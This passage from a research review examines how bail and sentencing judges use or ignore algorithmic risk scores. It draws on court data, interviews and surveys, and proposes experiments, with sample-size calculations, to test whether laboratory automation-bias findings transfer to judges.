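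A more dramatic finding is less certain. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have done by choosing at random, with a margin of error of about 28 points. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed court or were arrested. The estimated rate if everyone had been released is 14.7%. Together, these figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have missed court or been arrested, which would make them safer than the people the judges released. But the 14.7% estimate has a margin of error of about two points. At the top of that range, the rate for detained defendants would be about 21%, which would make them riskier than the people released.

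The comparison with the tool suggests that most of these judges relied on it too little, because they could have reduced misconduct by defendants, without detaining more people, by giving more weight to the tool's ranking.

### What the better judges did differently

Judges who did better than the tool overrode its recommendations about as often as judges who did worse, and at similar risk scores, but they chose different defendants. Telling every judge to defer more would help most of them but lose the useful corrections made by the best 10%.

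Angelova and colleagues could not rate individual judges reliably, so they compared judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the tool with all the others. The second, "high-skill" group therefore includes some judges who were probably no better than the tool. Years of experience, political party and a background as a prosecutor made no clear difference to which group a judge was in. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

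Both groups of judges used the facts behind the risk score in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information the tool left out. The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted much. They were more lenient than the better judges towards defendants with warning signs that did predict misconduct, such as a pretrial officer noting a threat to others.

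Unrelated events also affected the weaker judges. After they handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. The margin of error is more than four points for each group, so the gap between them is uncertain. But an alarming case could plausibly lead a judge to override a good recommendation of release.

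Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that bail judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. The judges followed the tool more when they had more to fear from a release, which suggests that even when they agreed with it, they were partly trying to avoid blame.

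Pretrial officers in the city recommended departing from the tool in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention, so some judges who overrode the tool may have been deferring to an officer instead of using their own judgement. The better judges also ordered supervision and drug or alcohol conditions more often. If those conditions prevented misconduct, part of these judges' apparent skill at spotting the tool's mistakes came from choosing better conditions.

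### Can all these results be true?

Judges in Maryland followed some wrong recommendations, hotline workers rejected many wrong scores, and most bail judges made things worse when they overrode the tool. These findings are compatible, partly because "wrong" has different meanings. In Maryland and Allegheny County, the errors violated the tool's own rules, and the correct answer could be found in the file. The bail tool's scores were mostly calculated correctly, as far as anyone knows, and its errors were forecasts that turned out to be wrong. Someone who is good at noticing a missing conviction may still be poor at guessing which of two similar defendants will miss court.

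Suppose a judge decides 1,000 bail cases, and miscalculated scores make the tool's recommendation wrong in 20 of them. The judge catches 15 of these errors and follows the other five recommendations. In the remaining 980 cases, the judge overrides the tool 165 times, correctly in 65 cases and wrongly in 100. In total, the judge overrides 18% of recommendations, as the real bail judges did. These overrides correct 80 of the tool's mistakes and introduce 100 new ones, so the judge makes 20 more mistakes than the tool would have made alone. This judge catches most clerical errors and commits some commission errors, but still relies on the tool too little.

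The evidence that people catch glaring errors but follow subtle ones is weak. Hotline workers corrected scores that were far too low, which fits the idea, but they seem to have corrected smaller underestimates about as well. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not separate large overestimates from small ones. The information workers could find in the records may have mattered more than the size of the mistake.

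Hotline workers were better at correcting scores that were too low, while Maryland judges in violent cases were better at resisting recommendations that were too high. Goulas and colleagues found that education experts corrected harsh scores less fully when they thought an AI had given them, but the Maryland results don't support expecting the same of judges. Perhaps people question advice most when following it would lead to the mistake they fear more. For a hotline worker, that mistake is leaving a child in danger. For a sentencing judge, it may be an excessive sentence, though a bail judge facing an election seems to fear a bad release more. If this explanation is right, the same judge could resist wrong scores in one direction and accept them in the other.

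## What judges say and do: interviews, observation and surveys

Court records show what judges decided, but not whether they read the risk score first. To find out, researchers have questioned judges and sometimes watched them at work. Some of these judges had never looked at the risk tool their court was supposed to be using. At least one described going straight to the score when there was no time to read the file.

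### A sentencing tool that judges did not read

Pennsylvania introduced its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020, for people convicted at trial or after a guilty plea with no agreed sentence. The instrument adds up points for age, sex, offence type and criminal record, but the judge never sees the total. If the risk is low or high, a small box on the sentencing form reads "Additional Information"; otherwise it reads "NA". "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a presentence report, which might show that the defendant is a good candidate for an alternative sentence.

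For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal judges from five counties, three probation officers, and four current or former staff of the state's Sentencing Commission. Only two of the judges said they regularly consulted the instrument, and neither could remember a case where it had affected the decision to order a report. Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. One did not believe the county was using such a tool and called a supervising judge during the interview.

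Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms does not explain this. About half of the judges worried that the instrument ignored a defendant's humanity, and some raised racial bias. But many wanted more data at sentencing, and a small majority supported risk tools at some stage of a criminal case. She gives three organizational causes instead:

- **County habits.** Some judges ordered a report for every trial case, some only for serious cases and some almost never, and none wanted to change. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, because in many counties they contain information that a judge can get by talking to the defendant.
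- **Changes to the instrument.** After years of public and internal opposition, the Commission removed the most controversial parts, including the display of the score. An earlier version would have shown judges how the defendant's score compared with other people's.
- **Poor communication.** The Commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it. Pruss also saw wider problems with how judges receive information. One judge was attending an online training session during the interview.

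The sample is small, and Pruss says she takes part in campaigns against this kind of technology. But critics of risk tools usually fear that judges will follow them uncritically, and she found the opposite. The Commission's analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports. Non-use may be more common than her interviews suggest, since some judges declined to take part because they knew nothing about the instrument.

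### How much Virginia judges said they used their tool

Virginia's judges knew their sentencing tool much better. The main evidence in *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) is an anonymous survey mailed to all 161 of the state's circuit court judges in the winter of 2017–18. Of the 85 who replied, eight in ten said they were familiar with the tool. About half said they always or almost always considered its result, and another third said they usually did. If the 76 judges who did not reply all ignored it, the share who always or almost always considered it would fall to about a quarter.

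The survey also asked judges how much they relied on the tool. About half said they relied equally on the tool and on their own experience, and about a third said they relied mainly on experience. Equal reliance corresponds roughly to a weight of advice of 0.5, but nobody knows how accurately these judges predict reoffending on their own, so nobody can tell from the answers whether they relied on the tool too much or too little. The survey was anonymous, so researchers cannot check the answers against the sentences the judges imposed.

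Some judges rejected the tool outright. One said they paid very little attention to the worksheets, adding, "I also don't go to psychics." Training on the tool consisted of two slides in a 26-slide presentation for new judges.

A shortage of treatment places also affected how judges used the tool. Seven in ten rated the alternatives to incarceration in their area, such as outpatient drug or mental health programmes, as less than adequate, and another 5% said they were virtually non-existent. One judge reported a thirteen-week wait for a first mental health interview. Three-quarters said more alternatives would change their sentencing. In a related analysis, Garrett and Monahan found that judges imposed more alternatives to jail in districts with more treatment resources, although those districts may differ in other ways.

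A judge may accept that a drug user is low-risk but still reject the recommended alternative sentence because no treatment is available. Virginia's modest rate of diversion is therefore only weak evidence that judges exercise independent judgement. But a shortage of treatment cannot fully explain that rate. Among low-risk people who received an alternative sentence in fiscal year 2016, only about a fifth were sent to substance abuse treatment, while 86% received supervised probation, often combined with something else.

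Six in ten of the judges thought that a rule requiring written reasons for refusing to divert a low-risk offender would increase diversion. Two-thirds opposed the rule, and several complained about the extra time. Such a rule could make judges agree with the tool more often simply because agreeing would take less work, without leading them to check the score more carefully.

### Bail judges who used scores selectively

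Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 bail judges in four large urban courts, 44% of the judges who handled bail hearings there, and observed 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. The judges described three pressures: too many cases and too little time, a legal duty to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions, and public criticism. They used the risk scores when doing so helped them manage these pressures and otherwise set the scores aside.

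The clearest description of something like automation bias came from a judge, whom Esthappan calls Brown, talking about time pressure. He said that when he had not prepared, he opened the file and went straight to the score because he had no time to read the rest. He used the score to guess whether the prosecutor would ask to hold the defendant. When he had more time, he looked for the reasons behind a high score and decided whether he agreed. This fits the laboratory finding that people rely more on an aid when they are busy. However, it is one judge's account of his own habits and does not show how often he decided this way or how many mistakes resulted.

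Other judges rejected scores that did not fit their view of a case. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old with a tenth of a gram of crack, whose high score came from a long criminal history, and said she would not follow the tool's recommendation of strict conditions. She also thought the tool missed some dangers, especially guns with extended magazines. What she did in court months later matched what she had said in her interview. Esthappan watched her interrupt a public defender who was citing his client's low score and order the man detained because he had carried such a gun.

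Public criticism gave judges a reason to cite a score whether or not it had persuaded them. Judge Hall said he sometimes used one to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up. This resembles the "reputational cover" that Albright proposes to explain bail judges' decisions. In most of the hearings Esthappan observed, judges opened by saying that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When a score was inconvenient, they said they were ruling "despite" it.

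Esthappan concludes that judges used scores to legitimize punitive decisions, although Hall's example concerns leniency. A judge who decides first and then cites whichever score supports the decision is not showing automation bias, because the score has not replaced any part of the judge's assessment. Esthappan suggests that researchers use court transcripts to measure how scores affect decisions, but transcripts will exaggerate the scores' influence if judges mention scores mainly when they help to justify a ruling.

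*The Intuitive-Override Model* (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues), which the federal courts published in 2021, reports similar accounts from interviews with judges who used the Public Safety Assessment in three cities that had adopted it early. All the judges found some value in the tool, but they called it one among many. They said they might override it in domestic violence cases, for example, where they wanted the police report and the victim's statement.

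Even the judges who liked the tool most tended to say it confirmed decisions they had already reached. They thought it would be more useful to younger and less experienced colleagues. One judge guessed that judges were right 50% of the time, the tool 60%, and the two together 80%. No data supported these figures, but a judge who believed them would have reason both to use the tool and to keep overriding it.

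### How far to believe what judges say

The main weakness of all these studies is that people often misjudge how much advice influences them. In an experiment by Green and Chen, reported in Government Technology, seeing a risk tool's predictions made participants give more weight to the risk that a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. The participants did not seem to realize that their thinking had shifted. In earlier experiments, Skitka's students relied on an aid they had underrated, and one legal professional dismissed algorithms as unreliable but changed every estimate to match an algorithm's.

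Judges' accounts of how they decide may not be accurate either. In Ebbesen and Konecni's bail study, judges said they weighed many factors but appeared to follow the prosecutor. Nine of the 15 judges Pruss interviewed said that judges dislike being told what to do, but did not include themselves. Seven said their own sentencing was better than their colleagues'. People who see themselves as exceptions may also be wrong about how much they rely on a tool.

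Decision-makers can also overestimate a tool's influence. The court commissioner in Dane County expected the Public Safety Assessment to have effects that the trial did not find. Esthappan cites a 2019 national survey in which 79% of judges said their decisions were always or often consistent with a pretrial tool's recommendations. Such consistency does not by itself show influence, since the Dane County commissioner matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases even when he had not seen it.

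A judge's statement that "I read the score, but it made no difference" is weak evidence, because the judge would have to know what would have happened without the score. A judge who says "I have never seen it" is reporting a simpler fact, which several of Pruss's judges were embarrassed to admit. Judge Brown's account also deserves some weight, because judges have little reason to invent a habit of skipping the file. But a few admissions cannot show how common the habit is, and judges who rely on scores without realizing it will not report it.

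### What interviews add to court records

Interviews can explain decisions that look identical in the data. In Pennsylvania, the Commission's figures showed that judges ordered presentence reports about as often as before, and Pruss learned from interviews that most had not looked at the recommendations. Without the interviews, a researcher could easily have concluded that judges had carefully considered each recommendation and rejected it. The figures would also fit recommendations that matched what judges already planned to do.

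Interviews can also uncover misunderstandings before they affect many cases. The label "Additional Information" can mean that a defendant is low-risk or high-risk, but one judge told Pruss that it might raise concern about how dangerous the defendant was. A judge who read it that way could treat a low-risk person as a threat. An analysis of the instrument's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the calculation would be correct.

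Most of the judges Pruss interviewed never read the tool's output, so they could not have shown automation bias towards it. This conclusion applies only to that instrument and does not extend to courts where judges read the score, such as those in Esthappan's study.

This evidence does not settle the question even for other risk tools in Pennsylvania. In some counties, probation officers include a different and more detailed risk assessment in presentence reports, and some of the judges who ignored the state's instrument preferred this one. Judges said that even these reports never dramatically changed their minds, but such denials deserve little weight. In one county the report also recommends a specific sentence. If the probation officer relied too heavily on a risk score in making that recommendation, a judge who follows it could repeat the error without looking at the score.

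### Federal judges and public defenders in 2026

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) sent a survey to a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 responses. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research. Nearly half of respondents said their court administration had not offered them any training.

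The twelve tools listed in the survey were chatbots and legal research products, so it does not measure reliance on risk scores. Judges choose to consult a research tool, whereas a risk score usually arrives with the case papers whether or not they want it. Judges also reported how often they used a tool, but the survey did not cover whether they checked its answers. And 31 of the 112 responses came from bankruptcy judges, who do not set bail or sentence anyone.

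Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, gave public defenders software that predicted the sentence a client would receive. The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure whether it affected sentencing. Some did not want to change how they worked or doubted that the software would help. Others distrusted it because it lacked information they had about the case.

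The defenders' behaviour did not match their stated interest, which is another reason for caution about surveys. But the experiment is weak evidence about judges who use risk scores. Defenders want to predict a judge's decision, perhaps to advise a client on a plea offer, whereas judges use risk scores to predict what a defendant will do. The defenders could also leave the software unopened without having to explain themselves, while a judge who releases someone despite a high score may have to defend that decision in public.

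## Study designs that would test transfer

Interviews and court records rarely show how a judge would have decided without a risk score, and the experiments with judges never included a score that the researchers knew was wrong. Researchers could fill this gap with two studies of invented cases and two of real ones, which together would test whether the laboratory findings transfer to judges. Each study needs a definition of a wrong score that does not depend on knowing the right sentence.

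### Defining a wrong score

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that reoffending and missed court dates are fairly clear benchmarks, whereas legal correctness is much harder to measure. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by planting a mistake in the score. Suppose the file shows two past convictions but the scoring sheet counts five. The score is wrong by the instrument's own rules, whatever sentence the judge prefers, and a judge can find the mistake by comparing the sheet with the file.

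Researchers could also use a correctly calculated score that does not account for something important, such as a threat that appears only in the police report. This would test for omission errors, whereas the inflated score tests for commission errors.

The researchers still need a standard for counting a decision as wrong. In their study of decisions about guilt, Agudo and colleagues used witness statements that other people had already rated for how strongly each one suggested guilt or innocence, and had 52 volunteers rate the extra material the team wrote. For sentencing, a separate panel of judges could sentence each invented defendant without seeing a risk score. When the planted score is too high, the researchers could count a participating judge's sentence as wrong if it is harsher than 70% of the panel's sentences.

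By that definition, about 30% of judges who never see a score will also pass "wrong" sentences, many of which will be defensible. The researchers would look for a rise above 30% among judges who see the inflated score. The extra convictions do not exist, so they cannot justify harsher sentences.

Judges should also estimate the chance that the defendant will reoffend, because a wrong score may change the forecast without changing the sentence.

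### The same file with different scores

In the simplest experiment, researchers would randomly assign judges to four groups and give them all the same files. One group would see no score, one a correct score, and one a wrong score from a risk instrument. The fourth would see the same wrong number presented as a probation officer's estimate. The main outcome would be the share of wrong sentences. The table uses invented figures to show how researchers might interpret the results.

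| No score | Wrong score from instrument | Same number from officer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 31% | Judges defer to the instrument in particular |
| 30% | 45% | 45% | Judges follow the number whoever supplies it |
| 30% | 32% | 45% | Judges trust the officer more than the instrument |
| 30% | 31% | 30% | Wrong scores do little harm in cases like these |

The second pattern could come from anchoring or from ordinary deference to advice, and the experiment would not separate the two. The group with a correct score helps interpret the last pattern. If correct scores also change nothing, the judges probably ignored the scores rather than catching the errors.

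Researchers have already used most of the necessary methods with judges. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) reports an experiment in which 299 judges from seven countries spent up to 55 minutes on an international criminal appeal and chose a prison sentence. A computer recorded how they used the documents and randomly assigned each judge a short, medium or long sentence as an anchor. Precedent had a barely detectable effect, estimated to be smaller than the effects of the anchor and of legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. Anchoring is therefore a serious alternative explanation for any effect of a risk score, so the experiment needs the group that sees the officer's estimate.

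The main threat is that judges may behave differently when nobody will go to prison. Some will read carelessly, while others will read more closely than usual because researchers are watching. Judges may also suspect a trick if too many scores are wrong. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions by non-experts, paired each type of candidate with both a recommendation to grant parole and one to deny it. This design makes it easy to compare right and wrong advice, but the AI was wrong half the time, so participants had no reason to rely on its recommendations. An experiment with judges should use mostly correct scores.

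### How many judges would it take?

The answer depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose 30% of sentences are wrong without a score, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45%. That chance is the study's power. They also accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, which is the significance level. If each judge decides one case:

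judges per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.45 − 0.30)² ≈ 160

The figure 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much individual decisions vary by chance, and the last bracket is the difference the researchers want to detect.

The study needs fewer judges if each decides several cases, but ten decisions by one judge are less informative than one decision by each of ten judges, because a harsh judge tends to be harsh every time. The intraclass correlation measures this. It is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from lasting differences between judges. If it is 0.2 and each judge decides ten cases:

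design effect = 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

The design effect is the factor by which the number of decisions must grow to make up for the similarity among each judge's decisions. The study therefore needs 160 × 2.8 = 448 decisions per group, or about 45 judges with ten cases each. Each further case per judge reduces the number of judges needed by a smaller amount, and the study needs at least 32 judges per group however many cases each one decides.

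The ten cases include only those with a planted error. If two-thirds of the scores should be correct to keep the instrument believable, each judge has to decide 30 cases. At ten minutes a file, that takes five hours, so researchers may have to choose between realistic files and a manageable number of judges.

Testing whether a wrong number misleads judges more when it comes from an instrument than from an officer could require far more judges. If judges gave wrong sentences in 50% of cases when the number came from an instrument and 45% when it came from an officer, the study would need about 440 judges per group, even if each judge decided ten cases. A difference that small is realistic, because Kennedy and colleagues found that professionals gave an algorithm's advice only about 6% more weight than a judge's. An experiment with 45 judges per group could show that wrong numbers cause errors,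 but probably could not show whether the instrument's authority or the number itself was responsible.

### Checking after a run of correct scores

To test complacency, researchers would have to let judges get used to a tool. Judges could work through a simulated docket on a computer, with a score in each file. Half the judges would see only correct scores early on, and the other half would see a few with obvious mistakes. To vary the caseload, the researchers would give some judges 20 files and others 40 in the same two hours. Later, everyone would receive the same file with the same wrong score. The software would record which pages each judge opened and for how long.

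Dratsch and colleagues used part of this method with radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the first ten AI suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the study cannot show whether this made them more trusting.

*An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (Rønning, 2026), a trial registered at the University of Stavanger, tests this directly. The participants had at least a year's experience of leading others' work. A random half received helpful AI advice while valuing a warehouse and estimating the chance that a job candidate was outstanding. The other half decided the same two cases alone.

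In the third case, all participants decided whether to finish a product when a competitor already had a cheaper and better one. After answering, they received the same misleading advice to spend another $10 million because the company had already invested $90 million. They could then change their answers. The main outcome is how far participants moved towards the bad advice, and the trial tests whether those who had received good advice moved further. Rønning had finished collecting data but had posted no results by November 2026.

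Researchers should copy the decision to include every participant in the main analysis, whatever their first answer in the third case. The earlier advice may already have changed those answers, so an analysis limited to participants whose first answer was right could compare two different kinds of people.

Researchers would need to make three changes to test judges. In the Stavanger trial, the comparison group had no AI advice before the misleading case, so the groups differed in familiarity with the AI as well as in their reasons to trust it. Judges in both groups should therefore see scores from the start. Two good experiences with the AI may also be too few to build a habit, so judges should have more of them before the misleading case. Finally, judges in the docket experiment should not have to give an answer before the score appears, because a judge who has already answered has probably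 read the file, and the experiment is meant to test whether judges stop reading.

Researchers could use the page records to interpret the errors. If judges with the reliable tool open fewer pages and miss the planted error more often, that supports the attention account. If they open as many pages but still miss it, they may have trusted the score over the file, or looked at the right page without taking it in. If they open fewer pages but catch the error anyway, they have become more efficient.

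Moray and Inagaki's objection that it can be sensible to check a reliable tool less often also applies here. The fixed two hours would help to address it, because judges who check scores less have more time for the rest of the file. Researchers can then see whether these judges make better use of information unrelated to the score. If they don't, checking less brought no visible benefit.

Only the first planted error gives a reliable test of each judge, since anyone who notices it will probably check more afterwards. The study therefore needs about 160 judges per group to detect the same rise from 30% to 45%. It also compresses months of experience into an afternoon, and judges who know that the software is recording them may open pages they would normally skip. For these reasons, a null result would be weaker evidence about complacency than a positive one.

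### Changing the order in real cases

Courts could run a field trial that varies when judges see the genuine risk score, without planting mistakes in it. In a random half of cases, the judge would see the score from the start. In the other half, the judge would read the file and record a provisional decision before seeing the score and making a final decision. Judges would see the score before every final decision, so the trial would raise fewer ethical problems than one that withholds scores.

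Researchers ran randomized studies in courts decades before the Dane County trial. Imai and colleagues mention the Manhattan Bail Project and the Philadelphia Bail Experiment, which tested the effects of bail guidelines on judges' decisions. *A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022) tested a different outside influence.

The researchers would first compare how often the final decisions in each half matched the recommendation. More agreement when the score came first would suggest that an early score shapes how judges read the file. More agreement when it came second would suggest that a separate prompt draws attention to the score, as seems to have happened with the lay participants studied by Fogliato and colleagues. Equal agreement would suggest that order makes little difference, though judges could still be relying too much on the score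 in both halves.

The provisional decisions show roughly what judges would do without a score. Researchers could compare them with the final decisions in the same cases and with decisions in the cases where the score came first. Other researchers could use them too. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a study of combining human and AI predictions, reused the data from Fogliato and colleagues, but only for participants who had answered before seeing the instrument's prediction.

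A judge who knows that a score is coming may take less care over a provisional decision, so it is an imperfect substitute for a decision made without a score. The trial also can't identify which scores were wrong. At bail, researchers could compare misconduct and detention in the two halves. At sentencing, they could measure how far the score changed the judge's decision, but they would need recalculated scores to show that the change was towards an error.

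### How a trial can change the judges it studies

Suppose a judge sees scores in half of all cases. The judge might ignore them to treat everyone alike, but come to depend on them if they appeared every day. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, work out what such changes would do to a trial's results. They define a judge's responsiveness as the chance of following a recommendation that differs from what the judge would otherwise decide, and model three ways in which it could change:

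- **Exposure:** judges respond more as they see scores in a larger share of cases.
- **Limited capacity:** judges respond less as they see more "high-risk" predictions, because they can act on only so many.
- **Low trust:** judges respond less as they see the tool make more mistakes.

In all three models, each score changes how the judge responds to the next one. This violates an assumption of most trials, that showing a score in one case does not affect decisions in others.

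Suppose a tool recommends detention 10 percentage points more often than judges would order it on their own. Suppose also that judges follow the tool in 20% of disagreements when very few cases have scores, and that this share rises steadily to 60% when every case has one.

| How the trial assigns scores | Disagreements in which judges follow the tool | Measured rise in detention |
|---|---|---|
| By case, with scores in half of each judge's cases | 40% | 4 points |
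| By judge, with scores in all or none of a judge's cases | 60% | 6 points |

A court that randomized by case would find an effect of 4 points, but the effect would rise to 6 once judges received a score in every case. Under the limited-capacity model, the trial would instead overstate the effect of full use, because judges who receive a score in every case see twice as many high-risk warnings and respond less to each.

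Raji and Liu simulated these effects with data from Dane County, where the court had the printout only in even-numbered cases. When they varied how scores were divided among simulated judges, the estimated effect on decisions changed by up to a factor of ten for non-white women but hardly at all for white men. The simulation assumes that judges' responsiveness to the scores changes, so it shows how much the problem could matter if judges behave this way, but is not evidence that they do.

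Raji and Liu argue that the test Imai and colleagues used to look for effects between cases could not detect whether a judge's responsiveness depends on the share of cases with a printout. The test changed which cases had a printout but kept the share at about half. With the share fixed, a judge's responsiveness would settle at a steady level after enough cases, so only a trial that varied the share could reveal such an effect.

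Raji and Liu treat responsiveness as a measure of automation bias, but it does not distinguish following a correct recommendation from following a wrong one. Their low-trust model also depends on judges finding out when the tool was wrong, and they acknowledge that the model does not apply as written when detention makes it impossible to observe what a defendant would have done if released.

Despite their argument, some trials can still randomize by case, which removes differences in harshness by comparing each judge with himself or herself. Randomizing by judge measures the effect of full use but needs many judges. With the intraclass correlation used above, detecting a 15-point effect would take at least 32 judges per group, or 64 in all, even with thousands of cases per judge. The 62 bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues would fall just short, and Dane County could not run such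 a trial because one commissioner heard most of the cases.

A compromise is to assign some judges to see scores in every case, some in none and some in a random half. For cases with scores, researchers could then compare the decisions of judges who always see scores with those of judges who see them half the time. The trial that varies when judges see the score needs similar care, because judges who write a provisional decision in half their cases may begin to form one mentally in the rest.

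### Using errors that courts make themselves

Planting a wrong score in a live case could send somebody to prison. De-Arteaga and colleagues say a randomized field trial of wrong scores at the child-abuse hotline would not be ethically feasible, and the objection is at least as strong in a criminal court. Researchers can instead study accidental errors in scores, as Bushway and colleagues did with Maryland's worksheets.

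Researchers would recalculate each risk score and compare people with the same correct score and similar records, where the judge saw a wrong score for some of them. If decisions follow the displayed score, the error influenced judges. If decisions follow the correct score, the judges probably drew on the rest of the file.

Accidental errors are rarely random. The hotline's fault, for example, turned recorded facts into zeros, so it could affect only families who had such records. Errors may also be scarce. If one score in 50 is wrong, researchers need about 8,000 cases to find 160 wrong scores, and more if the same judges decide many of the cases.

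When a court adopts a new version of an instrument, researchers can run both versions on the same defendants and find those who move from moderate to high risk although nothing about them has changed. If judges become harsher towards this group but not towards defendants whose category stays the same, the score has probably influenced their decisions. Training often accompanies a new version, but it should affect decisions about both groups. However, the new scores may be more accurate, so this result would be evidence of influence but not necessarily of automation bias.

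A court may also change the cutoff for a recommendation. A defendant with 20 points might then not be recommended for diversion, even though an identical defendant was a month earlier. Only the recommendation has changed, so researchers can separate its effect from the effect of the score. They cannot count commission errors this way, because neither cutoff is wrong under the instrument's rules.

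All of these studies depend on good records, so courts should save the score as the judge saw it, the facts used to calculate it and the version of the instrument. They should also report faults, which De-Arteaga and colleagues say are common but seldom disclosed.

### Finding enough judges

The four-group experiment needs about 180 judges if each decides ten cases with planted errors. At Jonnson and Viljoen's response rate, recruiting them would take more than 3,000 invitations. Skeem and colleagues had 340 judges, so recruiting on this scale is possible, but they asked each judge for only one decision. More realistic tasks usually attract fewer people. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Kloehn had 32 federal judges spend 55 minutes on a single appeal.

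Recruitment also limited the Stavanger trial. The target was 200 eligible leaders, but the trial ended with 102 despite an extended deadline. If 30% of the comparison group ended up choosing the AI's bad option, about 57% of the other group would have to do so for a trial of that size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Law students are easier to recruit than judges, but they may decide cases differently. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same case to 31 federal judges and 91 students at elite law schools. The judges' decisions depended strongly on how sympathetic the defendant was but not on the law, while the students' decisions showed the opposite pattern. The two groups also differed in which documents they viewed.

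In their review *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, Holste and Spamann (2025) argue that only fairly realistic studies with real judges are likely to generalise to courts. They rely partly on evidence that lay people and judges behave very differently in specifically legal tasks. Predicting whether somebody will reoffend is not a specifically legal task, so experiments with lay people may be a better guide to judges' forecasts than to their sentencing decisions.

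Researchers could need fewer judges if each judge decided some cases without a score and others with a wrong score. With five cases of each kind and the same intraclass correlation, fewer than 30 judges in total could be enough to detect the rise from 30% to 45%. This estimate assumes that wrong scores affect all judges about equally and that seeing a score in one case does not change how a judge handles the next, which Raji and Liu give reasons to doubt.

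Researchers should probably run the experiment during judicial training, where attendance does not depend on an interest in risk tools. Judges should still be free to refuse.

### What would count as replication?

A result that is not statistically significant does not show that wrong scores are harmless. Before collecting data, researchers need to decide how large a rise in wrong decisions would matter, a limit called the equivalence margin.

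Researchers could base the margin on a tool's benefits. Suppose 70 of every 100 scores are right and each reduces the chance of a wrong decision by 5 percentage points. Together they would prevent an average of 3.5 mistakes. The other 30 scores would cancel that benefit if each raised the chance of a wrong decision by about 12 points, so 10 points is a reasonable margin if all mistakes are equally bad. A court that considers unjust imprisonment much worse than undue leniency would need a smaller margin for scores that are too high.

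The table applies the 10-point margin to the difference in wrong decisions between judges with a wrong score and judges with none.

| Result | Example of a 95% confidence interval, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely above 0, reaching 10 or more | +4 to +25 | The laboratory finding replicates |
| Includes 0, entirely below 10 | −9 to +7 | It fails to replicate at a size that matters |
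| Entirely between 0 and 10 | +1 to +8 | The effect exists but is too small to matter |
| Includes both 0 and 10 | −5 to +16 | Inconclusive |

Showing that an effect is absent takes more judges than detecting a large one. If wrong scores had no effect, a study with 45 judges per group and ten cases per judge would have only about an even chance of ruling out a 10-point rise. An 80% chance would require about 92 judges per group. The Stavanger trial had no preset margin for the size of effect to be ruled out and no formal power calculation. Its registration sensibly states that a null result will count as insufficient evidence, not as showing that the effect is absent.

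A failure to replicate would also mean little if the judges never noticed the score or the planted errors were too obvious. Researchers should ask judges afterwards what the score was, as Rønning did with the AI's last recommendation, but keep everyone in the main analysis. They should give the same cases to members of the public. If wrong scores mislead neither group, the cases may be unsuitable, and the study has not shown that judges differ from the public. If the scores mislead the public and the judges' interval lies entirely below 10 points, the case against transfer is much stronger.

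*An Experimental Investigation of Motivated Reasoning and Professional Judgment* compared 253 sitting judges with 800 members of the public. Both groups were divided along cultural lines on issues such as climate change, but when they interpreted statutes, only the public's answers varied with their cultural values. Legal training may therefore protect judges from some biases in legal work. Testing whether it also protects them when they read a forecast would require the same comparison with incorrect risk scores.
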